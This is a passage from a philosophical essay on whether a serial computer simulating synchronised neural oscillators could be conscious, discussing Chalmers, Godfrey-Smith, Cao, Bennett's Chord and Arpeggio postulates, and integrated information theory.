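Slowing also leaves coincidence detection intact. If the simplified neuron from earlier, which fires at 1.5 units, has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, two spikes arriving 5 milliseconds apart bring it to 1.61 units, so it fires. If the whole brain is then slowed by a factor of 144,000, so that one 40 Hz cycle takes an hour, the spikes arrive 12 minutes apart, but the time constant is now 24 minutes and the voltage still reaches 1.61 units. If only the gap between the spikes had grown, from 5 to 10 milliseconds, the voltage would have reached 1.37 units and the neuron would not have fired. The neuron's response depends on the ratio of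 the gap to the time constant, which stays the same when both grow by the same factor.

Nothing inside a uniformly slowed brain could reveal the change, because any internal clock would slow down too. The person would make the same judgements in the same order, including judgements about how long things took. Chalmers thinks the slow pace of the demon and its slips of paper hides what they have in common with a brain, and that someone who watched them sped up would see causal interactions just like those among the neurons.

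Uniform slowing is a strong argument against any theory that requires spikes to fall within a fixed number of milliseconds. With a tolerance of 1 millisecond, two spikes half a millisecond apart count as simultaneous in a normal brain. In the slowed brain the same spikes are 72 seconds apart and do not count, although they affect every neuron in the same way. A theorist who kept the fixed tolerance would have to say that consciousness had disappeared even though the brain still did exactly what it did before.

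But the argument doesn't show that serial execution is harmless. Spikes that coincide exactly in the normal brain also coincide in the slowed one, because a gap of zero multiplied by 144,000 is still zero. Integration windows stretch along with the gaps between signals, so simultaneity on the reader-effect reading is preserved too. A serial computer instead carries out updates one at a time. In a fast or slow brain, a late spike may miss the integration window and change what happens next, whereas a program that computes every update from the old values waits for a late update and gets the same result.

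The argument extends from a slow brain to a serial computer only if its organisation premise ignores physical timing altogether. Chalmers leaves open the related question of whether a simple system has experiences while it stays in a constant state, and mentions an intuition that experience requires some activity. In a run that takes an hour per cycle, each stored phase stays unchanged for most of every step.

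### Why organisation might be enough

Chalmers's main support for the organisation premise is the "dancing qualia" argument, where qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Suppose two systems had the same organisation but different experiences because one was made of neurons and the other of silicon. Someone could turn the first into the second by replacing small parts one at a time. Two of the systems along the way would differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences. Someone could then install both versions of the differing part in one person, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might change the person's experience of red to blue. But the rest of the brain would receive the same signals, so the person could not notice, remember or mention the change. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that experience depends on organisation.

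Chalmers says that a similar argument works for differences other than material, and one can construct a version for timing. In this version, a fast serial processor replaces a group of neurons that fire in synchrony. The processor computes the neurons' outputs one after another, stores them, and releases them together at the right moment, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals at the same times. If consciousness required simultaneous events within the group, flipping the switch would change the person's experience without their being able to tell. Because the outputs still coincide, this version tests only whether simultaneity matters inside the group. Chalmers would extend the result by replacing one group after another.

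According to Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block objects that such arguments beg the question, because they call it absurd that experience could change while function stays the same, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees. Block's objection applies to the organisation premise in general, not to timing in particular. It shows that Chalmers has not proved the premise, but the thought experiment still makes the premise hard to reject, because anyone who does so has to accept that a person's experience could change dramatically without the person being in a position to know.

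### How exact does the copy have to be?

Godfrey-Smith objects that no replacement could do exactly what a neuron does. How similar two systems are in function depends on how closely one looks, and timing is his main example. Some facts about timing clearly matter to how a brain works, including how long processes take and whether parallel processes coincide. A delay of a millisecond may matter very little, but it is still a difference in what the brain does. A system made of other materials can therefore resemble a brain to some degree but not duplicate its function perfectly. The small differences would accumulate as more neurons were replaced, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to assume that experience would stay the same.

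If "reproduces" means "copies exactly", this is an objection to the reproduction premise. It also weakens the dancing qualia argument, which requires the switch to leave the rest of the system unchanged.

When Godfrey-Smith gave this argument in a 2023 talk, Chalmers replied with a passage from *The Conscious Mind*, arguing that brains are noisy, so no process in them can depend on unlimited precision. If a simulation's errors are smaller than the noise, it behaves as the brain might have on another occasion. For example, if noise shifts a neuron's spikes by a millisecond from one cycle to the next, an error of a tenth of a millisecond in the simulated spikes removes nothing that the brain could have relied on.

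Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity, so differences compound, and comparing one operation at a time misses this. Compounding is less relevant to a theory on which synchrony has its effect within a tenth of a second than it would be to an attempt to copy a person for life.

Chalmers's reply also covers only small errors in simulated time. Noise never makes a 40 Hz cycle last an hour or makes a whole population of neurons act one at a time, so for differences that large Chalmers needs the organisation premise. Godfrey-Smith's objection leaves a similar gap, because it does not settle whether to compare wall-clock time or simulated time. A simulation that takes an hour per cycle is nothing like a brain in wall-clock time, but it could match one to within a microsecond in simulated time.

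Godfrey-Smith says that if a process underlying an experience goes on for another millisecond, the experience is different too. But this assumes that experience keeps pace with the physical process, which a defender of represented phase would deny. He also grants that, for all his point about similarity shows, a present-day computer could reproduce everything that matters much. He doubts that it could because of his separate view about large-scale electrical patterns in the brain.

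Godfrey-Smith credits many of these ideas to the philosopher Rosa Cao. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that a system's functions limit what it can be made of. Neurons do much more than send spikes. Nitric oxide diffuses between cells and affects signalling, ATP both stores energy and acts as a signal, and cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses. The more jobs a part has, the harder it is to find another material that can do them all.

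Cao objects only to the reproduction premise. Cao takes no position on the organisation premise and points out that the objection is compatible with it, since the same organisation might guarantee the same experience even if only something very like a brain could have that organisation. Most of Cao's argument concerns chemistry, but two parts involve time.

One objection is that speed is part of the function of many mental states, which depend on quick responses and on the right coupling in time to other processes or to the environment. Uniform slowing would preserve the coupling among internal processes, but it would preserve coupling to the environment only in a closed simulation, where the environment slows too.

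Simulating less than a millisecond of a single interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computation, so Cao suspects that the laws of nature make some simulations impossible in the time and space available. The limit on time doesn't apply to a slow simulation with no deadline, but the simulation still needs enough memory.

Cao's doubts about reproduction in another material mostly concern whole minds. Far fewer properties matter for a very specific capacity under restricted conditions, and Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing one. If synchrony makes a narrow contribution, such as marking which features belong together, a stored phase might make the same contribution however complicated neurons are. That would satisfy a theory's synchrony requirement, though it would not reproduce the rest of what a brain does.

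### Real time

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port raised the objection that concerns timing most directly, writing in 1995 that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time". As *Place of Time in Cognition* (2020) explains, they and other supporters of dynamical systems theory object to models that describe thinking as a series of separate steps between symbolic states. Step 5 comes after step 4, but the numbering does not show whether a millisecond or a minute passed between them. To predict how long a thought takes, the modeller must add timing assumptions that are not part of the computation. Van Gelder preferred equations in which the amount of change depends on how much time has passed.

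If cognition and consciousness both depend on real durations, then the organisation premise is false as Chalmers understands organisation. But a simulation of oscillators is not a typical example of what van Gelder and Port criticised. The interval Δt determines how far each phase moves in a step, so duration affects the result. The model lacks only a connection between Δt and physical time. Chalmers argues that a program with discrete steps can approximate a continuous process to any accuracy that matters, and he regards the dynamical approach as compatible with his own.

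Van Gelder was also less hostile to computers than this quotation suggests. His hypothesis was about people and other animals, and did not address whether a digital computer could think. According to Chrisley (1998), in *What might dynamical intentionality be, if not computation?*, van Gelder conceded that the hypothesis was not opposed to computation in general. Chrisley found this concession hard to reconcile with van Gelder's stance against computational theories.

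The best reason for tying cognition to real time is that animals act in a world that keeps changing while they think. This supports the kind of deadlines Dennett and Kinsbourne accepted, but it gives no reason to think that the processes inside an animal's brain have to happen at the same time.

Miłkowski (2011) argues instead that Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata are a poor tool for explaining behaviour, because timing is crucial to research on cognition but belongs to the physical implementation of a computation, not to the abstract computation. Two machines could implement the same automaton and have different reaction times, so the automaton alone cannot explain results such as the faster responses to related words that Melloni and colleagues measured. This is a good objection to Chalmers's claim that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition. It is a weaker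 objection to the organisation premise, because a fact needed to explain reaction times might still be irrelevant to whether someone is conscious.

### Simulating synchrony and having it

The philosopher John Searle accepts much of the reproduction premise. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he grants that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain, but he objects that simulating a process is not the same as having it. A simulated mind need not be conscious, just as a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. In *Can Computers Think*, Searle holds that the behaviour of the brain's elements causes mental processes, which take place in the structure those elements make up. A computer that runs a description of this behaviour may lack whatever causes mental processes.

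Searle objects to the organisation premise, and his objection does not depend on timing. It would apply equally to a computer that ran at the speed of the brain and updated every phase at the same instant.

Chalmers replies that some simulations have the property they simulate. For example, a simulation of a system with a causal loop contains a causal loop. He holds that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on organisation. A hurricane doesn't meet this condition because it has to consist of air and water moving at high speed. Billiard balls that acted on one another very slowly in the same causal pattern would not be a hurricane. Chalmers uses the dancing qualia argument to conclude that consciousness does meet the condition.

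Under Chalmers's rule, whether a serial simulation of synchrony has synchrony depends on what the term means. If it means that events occur at the same real time, synchrony does not depend on organisation alone, so the simulation lacks it. The simulation does have synchrony if the term means that agreement between two states increases their joint influence on a third, because that depends on organisation alone. The effects premise implies that only this second kind of synchrony matters to consciousness.

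A theorist who thinks consciousness needs simultaneous events can make Searle's objection more precise. Searle thinks that the simulation lacks the brain's causal powers, but he does not say which of the brain's physical properties provide them. The theorist can name one, that events in the brain happen together in real time. Chalmers's account of implementation does not rule this out, since his hurricane example shows that speed can be essential to what something is. But it is easy to explain why a hurricane needs fast-moving air, because the speed does the damage. The theorist still has to explain what simultaneity contributes to consciousness, if a system that computes the same results one at a time would behave in the same way.

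## The argument that contributing events must occur together

In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett argues that a serial computer could behave exactly like a conscious system without being conscious, because everything that makes up a conscious moment may have to be physically present at one instant. Bennett does not reject functionalism, since experience could still depend entirely on what a system does, including when it does it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, treats real timing similarly. If a task includes correct timing, not every material with the right abstract structure can carry it out. This conflicts with the wording of some definitions of functionalism, but a functionalist could add timing to the definition.

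### Ingredients and windows

The argument uses Stack Theory, Bennett's own framework for describing one system at several levels of detail. A high-level description, such as "this system sees a red square", corresponds to a set of conditions on the system's physical state, called the *ingredients* of the moment. Each ingredient is true in only some physical states, and all of them are true together only in the states they share. Bennett proved that translating a description down to the lowest level never changes the states in which it is true.

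A *window* is a series of consecutive physical states that contains one conscious moment. The paper measures time by counting changes, so the count does not advance if nothing changes. Two events are simultaneous if they happen at the same count. One high-level moment can span many low-level steps, just as one update in an oscillator network takes many clock cycles.

In logical notation, the two conditions from earlier, occurrence and co-instantiation, differ only in the order of their symbols. Here p stands for an ingredient, u for an instant in the window, ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is":

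Ingredient-wise occurrence: ∀p ∃u (p is true at u)

Co-instantiation: ∃u ∀p (p is true at u)

One can check the occurrence of each ingredient at a different instant, but must test all of them at the same instant to check co-instantiation.

Bennett shows the difference with a system that has three possible states, a, b and c. Ingredient p is true in states a and c, and ingredient q is true in b and c, so both are true only in c. Suppose the window has two instants, and the system is in state a at the first and b at the second. Then p and q both occur within the window, but never at the same instant. If the system had gone from a to c instead, both would have been true at the second instant. The two conditions always agree if the window contains only one instant or the moment has only one ingredient.

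Everyone can accept this result. In a follow-up paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) call it a standard fact of modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with notions such as "possibly" and "at some time". The dispute is over which of the two conditions consciousness requires.

### Chord and Arpeggio

Bennett names two possible answers after ways of playing notes. Under *Chord*, a moment can be conscious only if all its ingredients are true together at some instant in the window. Under *Arpeggio*, each ingredient must be true at some point in the window, but in at least some conscious moments they are never all true at once. In an earlier version of the paper, Bennett called these postulates StrongSync and WeakSync.

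Arpeggio's second clause contradicts Chord, and Perrier and Bennett stress that Arpeggio is not just a weaker version of Chord. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, however, Bennett uses "Arpeggio" to mean only ingredient-wise occurrence, which every system that satisfies Chord also satisfies.

Chord is a version of the co-occurrence reading. Arpeggio differs from the relational reading because it still requires the ingredients to occur within a window. If that window were 20 milliseconds of wall-clock time, a simulation that took an hour to compute one cycle would fail both Chord and Arpeggio. It could pass Arpeggio only if the window lengthened in step with the simulation's slowdown, which Bennett's way of counting time allows.

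For the same reason, the argument from uniform slowing does not defeat Chord. It works only against a fixed tolerance in milliseconds. Ingredients that overlap in a normal brain also overlap in a slowed one, so a defender of Chord can agree that both brains are conscious.

The algebra shows that the postulates differ and that the difference could matter for some kinds of hardware. But as Bennett acknowledges, it cannot by itself show which postulate is true.

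### Why a serial processor fails under Chord

To apply the postulates to hardware, Bennett imagines a system with n contributors, each of which is active or inactive at any instant. The system's state consists of some data and a list of the currently active contributors. Each ingredient has the form "contributor i is active". The architecture's *concurrency capacity*, c, is the largest number of contributors that can be active at one instant.

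At most c contributors can be active at any instant. If c is less than n, at least one of the n contributors is therefore always inactive and its ingredient is false, so the n ingredients are never all true at once. A longer window doesn't change this. Ingredient-wise occurrence is still possible, because the system can activate the contributors in turn.

If a processor activates four contributors one at a time, a window of four steps includes all of them, but only one is active at each step. A processor that can activate two at a time needs only two steps, but it still never has all four active at once. Bennett proposes measuring this difference by comparing the shortest window in which every contributor is active at some point with the shortest in which all are active together. For both processors, the second length is infinite.

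Under Chord, a strictly serial computer cannot have any experience that requires two or more contributors to be active at once, whereas under Arpeggio it might. Bennett adds that real machines are not perfectly sequential, so one also has to ask which physical scale of concurrency matters. Even a processor that updates one oscillator at a time switches many transistors together.

### Two-way exchange and the size limit

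In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett adds a second requirement to Chord, that the places carrying the ingredients, which he calls sites, exchange signals in both directions within the window. Two distant neurons could be in the right states at the same instant by coincidence, and it is hard to see why they would need to exist together if they did not interact.

This requirement limits how large a conscious system can be. Suppose the window lasts for a time θ and signals travel no faster than v. If a signal and its reply must both fit into the window, at least one of the two journeys takes no longer than θ/2. Two sites that have to communicate directly can therefore be at most vθ/2 apart. If the two sites with the most links between them are h links apart, the diameter D of the whole system satisfies:

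D ≤ κvθ, where κ = h/2

If all the sites communicate through a central hub, any two are two links apart and κ is 1. If every site communicates directly with every other, κ is ½. In Bennett's example, the window is 20 milliseconds and signals travel at 10 metres per second, so the largest possible diameter is 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 centimetres without one. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so it would be within the limit with a hub but exceed it without one. With a window of 50 milliseconds, which Bennett uses elsewhere in the paper, it would be within the limit in both cases.

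The theorem sets no limit on the number of links. In a chain of ten, κ is 5, so the system can be five times as long as the distance a signal travels in one window. At that length, the two ends would count as parts of one moment even though neither could affect the other during it. The size limit therefore depends heavily on which sites the theorist requires to communicate directly.

Bennett also simulated sites arranged in a circle that exchange messages with random delays. The chance of a unified moment fell sharply as the circle approached the predicted maximum size. But Bennett counted a moment as unified only if every required exchange finished in time, so the result confirms that the geometry works with delays but gives no independent reason to think that consciousness requires exchange.

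Bennett argues that a theorist can't avoid the limit by choosing a longer window, because the window's length depends on the mechanism that combines the ingredients, such as recurrent loops or a cycle of oscillation. Each ingredient may also need to last until the others arrive, in which case the window can be no longer than the lifetime of the shortest-lived ingredient.

Delay alone can determine whether a brain and a connected external processor form one moment. They could if the processor were nearby, a round trip took 10 milliseconds, and the window lasted 20 to 50 milliseconds. If the processor were far away and a round trip took longer than the window, Bennett would count them as two systems taking turns.

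A language model running in a data centre easily satisfies the size limit, because signals cross the building and return within microseconds, and light in optical fibre travels about 4,000 kilometres in 20 milliseconds. Bennett holds that the model still fails the co-instantiation requirement, because conventional hardware updates only a fraction of its values in any clock cycle. Bennett reaches a similar conclusion about the Conscious Turing Machine, a design by Manuel Blum and Lenore Blum that makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many processors. Chord would require the machine to run on a new kind of hardware that could broadcast synchronously, whereas Arpeggio would not.

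### Stored values or active updates

Bennett's own result about persistence makes these verdicts less secure. If every ingredient becomes true within the window and stays true until it ends, all of them are true together once the last one becomes true. Similarly, when a pianist plays an arpeggio with the sustain pedal down, all the strings are sounding by the last note.

Computer memory keeps a value after the processor has computed it, as the sustain pedal keeps a note sounding after the key is released. In the earlier example of two oscillators, the processor may have computed the new phases, 0.421 for A and 0.579 for B, one after the other, but memory then held both. The ingredients are therefore co-instantiated if they are the stored phases, but not if they are the updates, which a serial machine performs one at a time.

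The concurrency theorem applies only to ingredients of the second kind. In Bennett's model, every ingredient concerns the list of active contributors, and none concerns the data. A stored phase would be part of the data, which the concurrency capacity does not limit. The theorem is correct, but it therefore rules out serial computers only if consciousness depends on simultaneous activity rather than simultaneous states.

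Stack Theory itself gives some support for counting stored states. It identifies the meaning of a description with the physical states in which the description is true. The statement that two simulated oscillators are in phase is true whenever memory holds matching numbers for them, whether or not the processor is updating either one, so its physical meaning is a set of conditions on memory cells.

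Perrier and Bennett count some stored information as co-instantiated. Their paper is about agents that combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and tools. They ask whether the parts of an agent's identity, such as its role and safety constraints, are present together when the agent acts. A part is active if it can affect what the model does next, for example because the necessary words are in the text the model is about to process, or because the scaffold has set a control flag. Information that the scaffold has not retrieved from a database is stored but not active.

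By this standard, the phases in an oscillator network are active because the next update step will read all of them. Perrier and Bennett similarly describe the beliefs and goals that older agents keep in lasting data structures as "jointly available by construction". This description does not require a parallel processor.

Perrier and Bennett's unit of time is also much longer than a clock cycle. One step is a call to the language model, a use of a tool, or a change to memory. A cloud-hosted model with all the relevant text in its prompt could satisfy co-instantiation at this scale and fail it at the scale of clock cycles. Perrier and Bennett do not claim that such an agent would be conscious, but they do say that, under Chord, their measure of co-instantiation gives a necessary condition for consciousness. The same hardware can therefore pass or fail Chord depending on the time scale used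 to describe it, and neither paper explains how to choose the right one for consciousness.

The agents also show an ordinary reason why it can matter that pieces of information are present together. Suppose one safety constraint is in the prompt at even-numbered steps and another at odd-numbered steps. Every window of two steps contains both constraints, but no decision takes account of both, so the agent will fail any task that requires them together. An oscillator network updated serially has no comparable failure, provided that the program keeps the old phases until every update has used them, because each calculation then has all the values it needs.

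Bennett could reply that a stored number does nothing until the processor reads it, and that a conscious moment consists of things acting on one another. This is a reasonable defense of the verdict on serial machines, but a defender of Chord then has to apply the same standard to brains.

### Would spikes in a brain pass?

A spike is the most obvious example of neural activity, but spikes are brief and never perfectly aligned. Suppose n neurons each fire once at random within the same short interval, and let r be the length of a spike as a fraction of that interval. The probability that all the spikes overlap at some instant is:

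P = n × rⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1) × rⁿ

If the interval is 5 milliseconds and each spike lasts 1 millisecond, r is 0.2 and two spikes overlap 36% of the time. The probability that ten neurons' spikes all overlap is about 1 in 240,000. If the ten neurons fire this way in every cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm, all ten spikes will overlap about once every 100 minutes.

Such neurons would still be well synchronised by the usual measures. Their phases would all lie within 72 degrees, and R would be about 0.94 for a large group scattered this way. If all the spikes began within 1 millisecond, they would always overlap, so Chord could hold for small groups with the precision that Engel and Singer had in mind. But a moment of human experience presumably involves far more than ten neurons. Given conduction delays and the non-zero lags found in many recordings, a theory with spikes as its ingredients would probably imply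 that people are almost never conscious.

At the scale of neurons, Bennett allows the ingredients to include not only spikes but also membrane potentials (the voltages across the cells' outer membranes) and the states of synapses, which last longer than spikes. If each spike is followed by a change in voltage that lasts 10 milliseconds, and the ten neurons fire within 5 milliseconds of one another, all ten changes are present together for at least 5 milliseconds. The brain then satisfies Chord, as it does on Bennett's estimate of how long a configuration of cortical activity lasts.

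The brain satisfies Chord because its states persist, and the serial computer could satisfy it in the same way. If only brief events count as ingredients, both seem to fail. If lasting states count, both can pass. To separate them, Bennett needs a reason to count a raised voltage but not a stored number. One possible reason is that the voltage continuously drives currents in the cell, while the number is only held in memory. That difference could be important, but it concerns the kind of physical process involved, not simultaneity. Stored numbers can exist at the same instant as each other, just as voltages can.

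### The evidence from brains

Bennett treats Chord as a working hypothesis that new evidence could overturn. To support it, Bennett cites the 2007 experiment on seen and unseen words, which found stronger phase-locking for seen words but not at zero lag. Bennett also cites two studies that used magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain directly.

In the first, Marcello Massimini and colleagues (2005) applied the pulses through the skull and recorded the brain's electrical response on the scalp. During non-REM sleep, when consciousness fades, the response was strong near the stimulated area but did not spread. Bennett takes this to mean that each area can still respond on its own but the areas no longer respond together.

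The result supports the exchange requirement better than it supports co-instantiation. During sleep, activity stopped spreading from one area to others, and activity that spreads reaches different places at different times. A theorist who thought that consciousness required communication between areas, but not a shared instant, would have predicted the same result.

The second study, by Adenauer Casali and colleagues (2013), introduced the perturbational complexity index, a score for how widely the response to a pulse spreads and how much it differs from place to place. The index tracks the level of consciousness across waking, sleep, anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness. Bennett reads it as a sign of coordinated engagement across the brain. But if every area responded to the pulse in the same way at the same moment, the score would be low. The index is good evidence that consciousness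 goes with complex interaction, but it gives little reason to think that the interacting events have to coincide.

All three studies share a more basic limitation. They could not separate phase relations from real timing, because the two always change together in a brain. The experiments would therefore have given the same results whether Chord is true or consciousness depends only on phase relations and their effects. They can show that coordination matters to conscious brains, but not whether a computer with the same coordination among its stored phases would lack something consciousness requires.

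Bennett compares Chord only with Arpeggio, which makes the evidence look more favourable to Chord than it is. Arpeggio as stated does not require the ingredients to affect one another, so any sign that interaction matters seems to count against it. The argument for represented phase also requires interaction, because the phases have to influence later states.

### Testing the postulates

Bennett proposes an experiment with two machines that behave identically, at least in what they report, but have different concurrency capacities. One can activate all the contributors to a complex content at once, and the other only a few at a time. The experimenter would measure how long a window each machine needs for all the contributors to occur, and how long a window it needs for them to occur at the same time. Chord predicts that a machine can be conscious of the content only if all the contributors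 occur at the same time within a finite window. Under Arpeggio, it may be enough for each contributor to occur at some point in the window.

The experimenter cannot find out which machine is conscious, because the machines give the same reports by design and the two measured windows describe only the hardware. Perrier and Bennett accept that we cannot directly observe whether an artificial agent has an experience. The proposed experiment would establish whether the machines differ in the way that matters according to Chord, but it could not show that this difference matters for consciousness.

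A test on people is more promising, since people's reports are evidence about their experience. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett suggests recording brain activity in fine detail and choosing a set of ingredients and a marker of unified experience, such as a behavioural report. The experimenter would then look for time windows in which every ingredient occurs, but never all at the same time. If the marker still indicates a unified moment in such a window, Chord is wrong for that marker.

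The overlap calculation suggests that such windows would be easy to find if the ingredients were spikes in a large group of neurons. A defender of Chord could respond by switching to ingredients that last longer. The test is therefore useful only if the experimenter fixes the ingredients in advance, for reasons other than whether they overlap. Using phase synchrony as the marker, which Bennett lists as an option, would also be circular, because the test is meant to find out whether unified experience needs that kind of coordination.

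There is no decisive test of Chord, but because it might be true, Bennett thinks people should regard the moral status of some systems as highly uncertain and be cautious about deploying them. These are systems whose ingredients occur close together in time but rarely or never at the same time.

### Does Arpeggio let in almost anything?

Bennett's other main argument for Chord is that the alternative is too permissive. If the time window is long enough and the ingredients can be chosen freely, each ingredient will occur at some point in almost any physical system. A river, a galaxy or an old rock might then be conscious. Bennett describes this as a collapse into panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. That view would be of limited use to scientists because it does not distinguish conscious systems from others.

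Arpeggio makes occurrence necessary for consciousness, but this charge treats it as sufficient. A theorist who accepts Arpeggio can add other conditions. Bennett points out that Stack Theory already requires a conscious system to have at least a minimal self, which distinguishes the effects of its own actions from events it merely observes. Rivers and rocks have no such self. Bennett also proved that, in a system without the right structure, the chance of finding a candidate for such a self falls exponentially with the number of different states it passes through. These restrictions apply whether or not the ingredients have to be true together.

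Chord is just as permissive if any ingredients are allowed. At any instant, every atom in a boulder has a position, so countless facts about its atoms are true together. The atoms also affect one another. Sound travels through granite at roughly 5 kilometres per second, or about 100 metres in 20 milliseconds, so a boulder easily satisfies the size limit. The requirement for a self stops it from counting as conscious.

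Bennett's verdict on ant colonies also depends on what counts as an ingredient. Signals in a colony travel at the walking speed of ants, around a centimetre per second, so they take about 1,000 seconds to cross a colony 10 metres wide. That is too slow for brief events in the ants' brains to form a single moment. But pheromone trails can last for hours. If the trails are the ingredients, the size limit rises to about 100 metres and the colony falls within it. Bennett then relies on other requirements, including concurrency and the self, and concludes only that consciousness in a colony would be hard to establish at that scale. Neither Chord nor Arpeggio can identify conscious systems without an independent account of what the ingredients are.

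### Exchange without a shared instant

A theorist who finds Arpeggio too weak could, instead of adopting Chord, require the parts of a system to influence one another within a window, without requiring all the ingredients to be true at one instant. In *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, Sendall (2025) starts from a common assumption of this kind, that an extended system is unified if its internal interactions are dense and recurrent enough over some characteristic time. Sendall then considers what happens near a boundary that signals can cross in only one direction, such as the horizon of a black hole. The boundary can break the loops of cause and effect that sustain the unity, even though nothing unusual happens to the matter on either side.

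Bennett regards this work as complementary and presents the horizon as a limiting case of the size limit, in which no reply can ever arrive. But an exchange requirement alone excludes the coincidences that worried Bennett, because two neurons that happened to be in the right states without affecting each other would not count as unified.

It is less clear what co-instantiation adds. Bennett describes a conscious system as one in which "each co-instantiated ingredient simultaneously acts upon the others". Things in different places cannot act on each other simultaneously, because every influence takes time to travel. The musical analogy has the same weakness. The notes of a chord interact because their sound waves overlap when they reach the same string or ear, and musicians at different distances from it might have to play at slightly different times for the waves to arrive together.

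A serial program can meet an exchange requirement. In the example with two oscillators, A's phase affects B's during the first update step, and B's new phase affects A's during the second. If the window is long enough for both steps, the exchange is complete, even though the processor never updated both oscillators at once.

Someone could still deny that this is the right kind of exchange, because A and B never act on each other directly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, describes a view on which consciousness requires physical causal integration. On this view, an ordinary computer destroys that integration by moving data in sequence between a separate memory and processor, even if the algorithm it runs is full of mutual dependencies. Neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain and combine memory and processing in the same units,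 would be more likely to have it. This objection would count against a serial computer even if all its ingredients were present at one instant, so it avoids the problem that stored values pose for Chord.

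## Theories that require physical causes, fields or continuous dynamics

A theorist can deny that represented phase is enough for consciousness without claiming that the events behind a conscious moment must happen at the same time. Integrated information theorists require a certain kind of physical cause, some other theorists require an electromagnetic field, Godfrey-Smith requires large-scale electrical patterns, and Anil Seth requires living matter. A number in memory seems to provide none of these. Physical simultaneity matters much more to the field theories than to the others, but a computer that updated every phase at the same instant would still fail all four requirements.

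### Intrinsic causal power

Integrated information theory has the most detailed account of physical causal integration. Its proponents start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and definite, and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that the system needs causal power over itself, so that its present state makes some of its own past and future states more likely than others. They call this power intrinsic because it does not depend on anyone observing or interpreting the system.

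In a small circuit, gate C might be on if exactly one of gates A and B was on a step earlier, and off otherwise. If C is off, A and B must have been in the same state, and any AND gate that C feeds will be off a step later. C's state therefore limits which states could have come before and which can come next, whatever anyone uses the circuit for.

The system also has to be integrated, meaning that it has more causal power than its parts would have separately. As a simplified example, suppose that two units can each be on or off, and that each copies the other's last state. If all four combinations were equally likely a step ago, the present combination identifies which one occurred, which is 2 bits of information. If random signals replaced the connections between the units, the present combination would carry no information about the earlier one, so all 2 bits depend on the connections.

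If each unit copies its own last state instead, the pair still carries 2 bits of information about its past, but each unit supplies one bit on its own, so separating the units loses no information. Two such units could switch on together and stay on together without forming a whole, so coincidence in time is not enough for integration.

The theory's actual measures are more elaborate. According to *Integrated information theory* (2026), one measure, φs, concerns the information that a system's state contains about the whole system one time step earlier and later, beyond what its parts account for. Another, Φ, adds up the integrated information of the system's sets of parts. The number of sets grows exponentially with the system's size, so researchers can do the full calculation only for very small networks. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) explains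 that examples in the literature typically have three to six units.

### The choice of time scale

The calculated integrated information depends on the length of the time step, and the theory has a rule for choosing that length. One can describe a brain as molecules changing every nanosecond or as neurons changing every 100 milliseconds. In principle, a theorist calculates the integrated information for every set of units at every scale, then selects the set and scale with the highest value. Tononi and Koch call the selected set a complex. They think the relevant scale for human consciousness is probably neurons over about 100 milliseconds.

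At that scale, fast synchrony has no special role in the theory. A 40 Hz rhythm completes four cycles in 100 milliseconds. If a neuron's state is something like "firing strongly for 100 milliseconds", Tononi and Koch's example, two neurons can both be in that state whether their spikes are in phase or half a cycle apart. The phase difference would then matter only if it changed how strongly other neurons fired.

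The theory does not require neurons to fire. A silent neuron can contribute to an experience if it could have fired, because its silence, like its firing, makes some past and future states less likely. A neuron disabled by a drug would be just as silent but would contribute nothing. Tononi and Koch conclude that a nearly silent cortex might still be conscious. People lose consciousness during generalised seizures, when neural activity is intense and synchronous, and Tononi and Koch attribute this to the interactions between neurons becoming too uniform.

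Uniform slowing should make no difference either, because the best time step would lengthen by the same factor and each state would constrain the next exactly as before.

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out that two scales could tie for the highest value, in which case the rule for choosing a scale would not determine where the experience is. An exact tie seems unlikely in a brain, so this is more a gap in the definition than a practical problem. A bigger problem is that nobody can calculate the values for a real brain or computer, so the 100-millisecond figure comes from psychology and not from the theory's mathematics.

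### Why a computer would split into small units

Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer running it. The computer is as real as a brain, but they argue that one has to analyse its transistors, not the simulated neurons. They suspect that this analysis would find no large complex, because each gate in a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few. The machine would instead split into many tiny complexes with very little integrated information, each existing at the time scale of the clock. A 1 GHz clock completes 100 million cycles in the 100 milliseconds of one moment of human experience.

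*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to pairs of simple systems made of on–off units. In each pair, a basic stored-program computer simulates the other system and is functionally equivalent to it. According to the theory, the two can still differ in experience, whatever the simulated system does. Simulating synchronised oscillators would therefore bring a computer no closer to experience than sorting a list. The paper concludes that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without reproducing human experience.

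Circuits with only three units can perform the same function through different causes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reproduces an example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2022) in which three circuits all count to eight. Two are integrated, one with a higher Φ than the other. The third has a φs of zero and splits into two smaller complexes.

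Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, designed a similar pair of circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. Both circuits store the count in three bits, but one has feedback and a Φ above zero, while the other has no feedback and a Φ of zero. The difference comes from how each circuit encodes the numbers.

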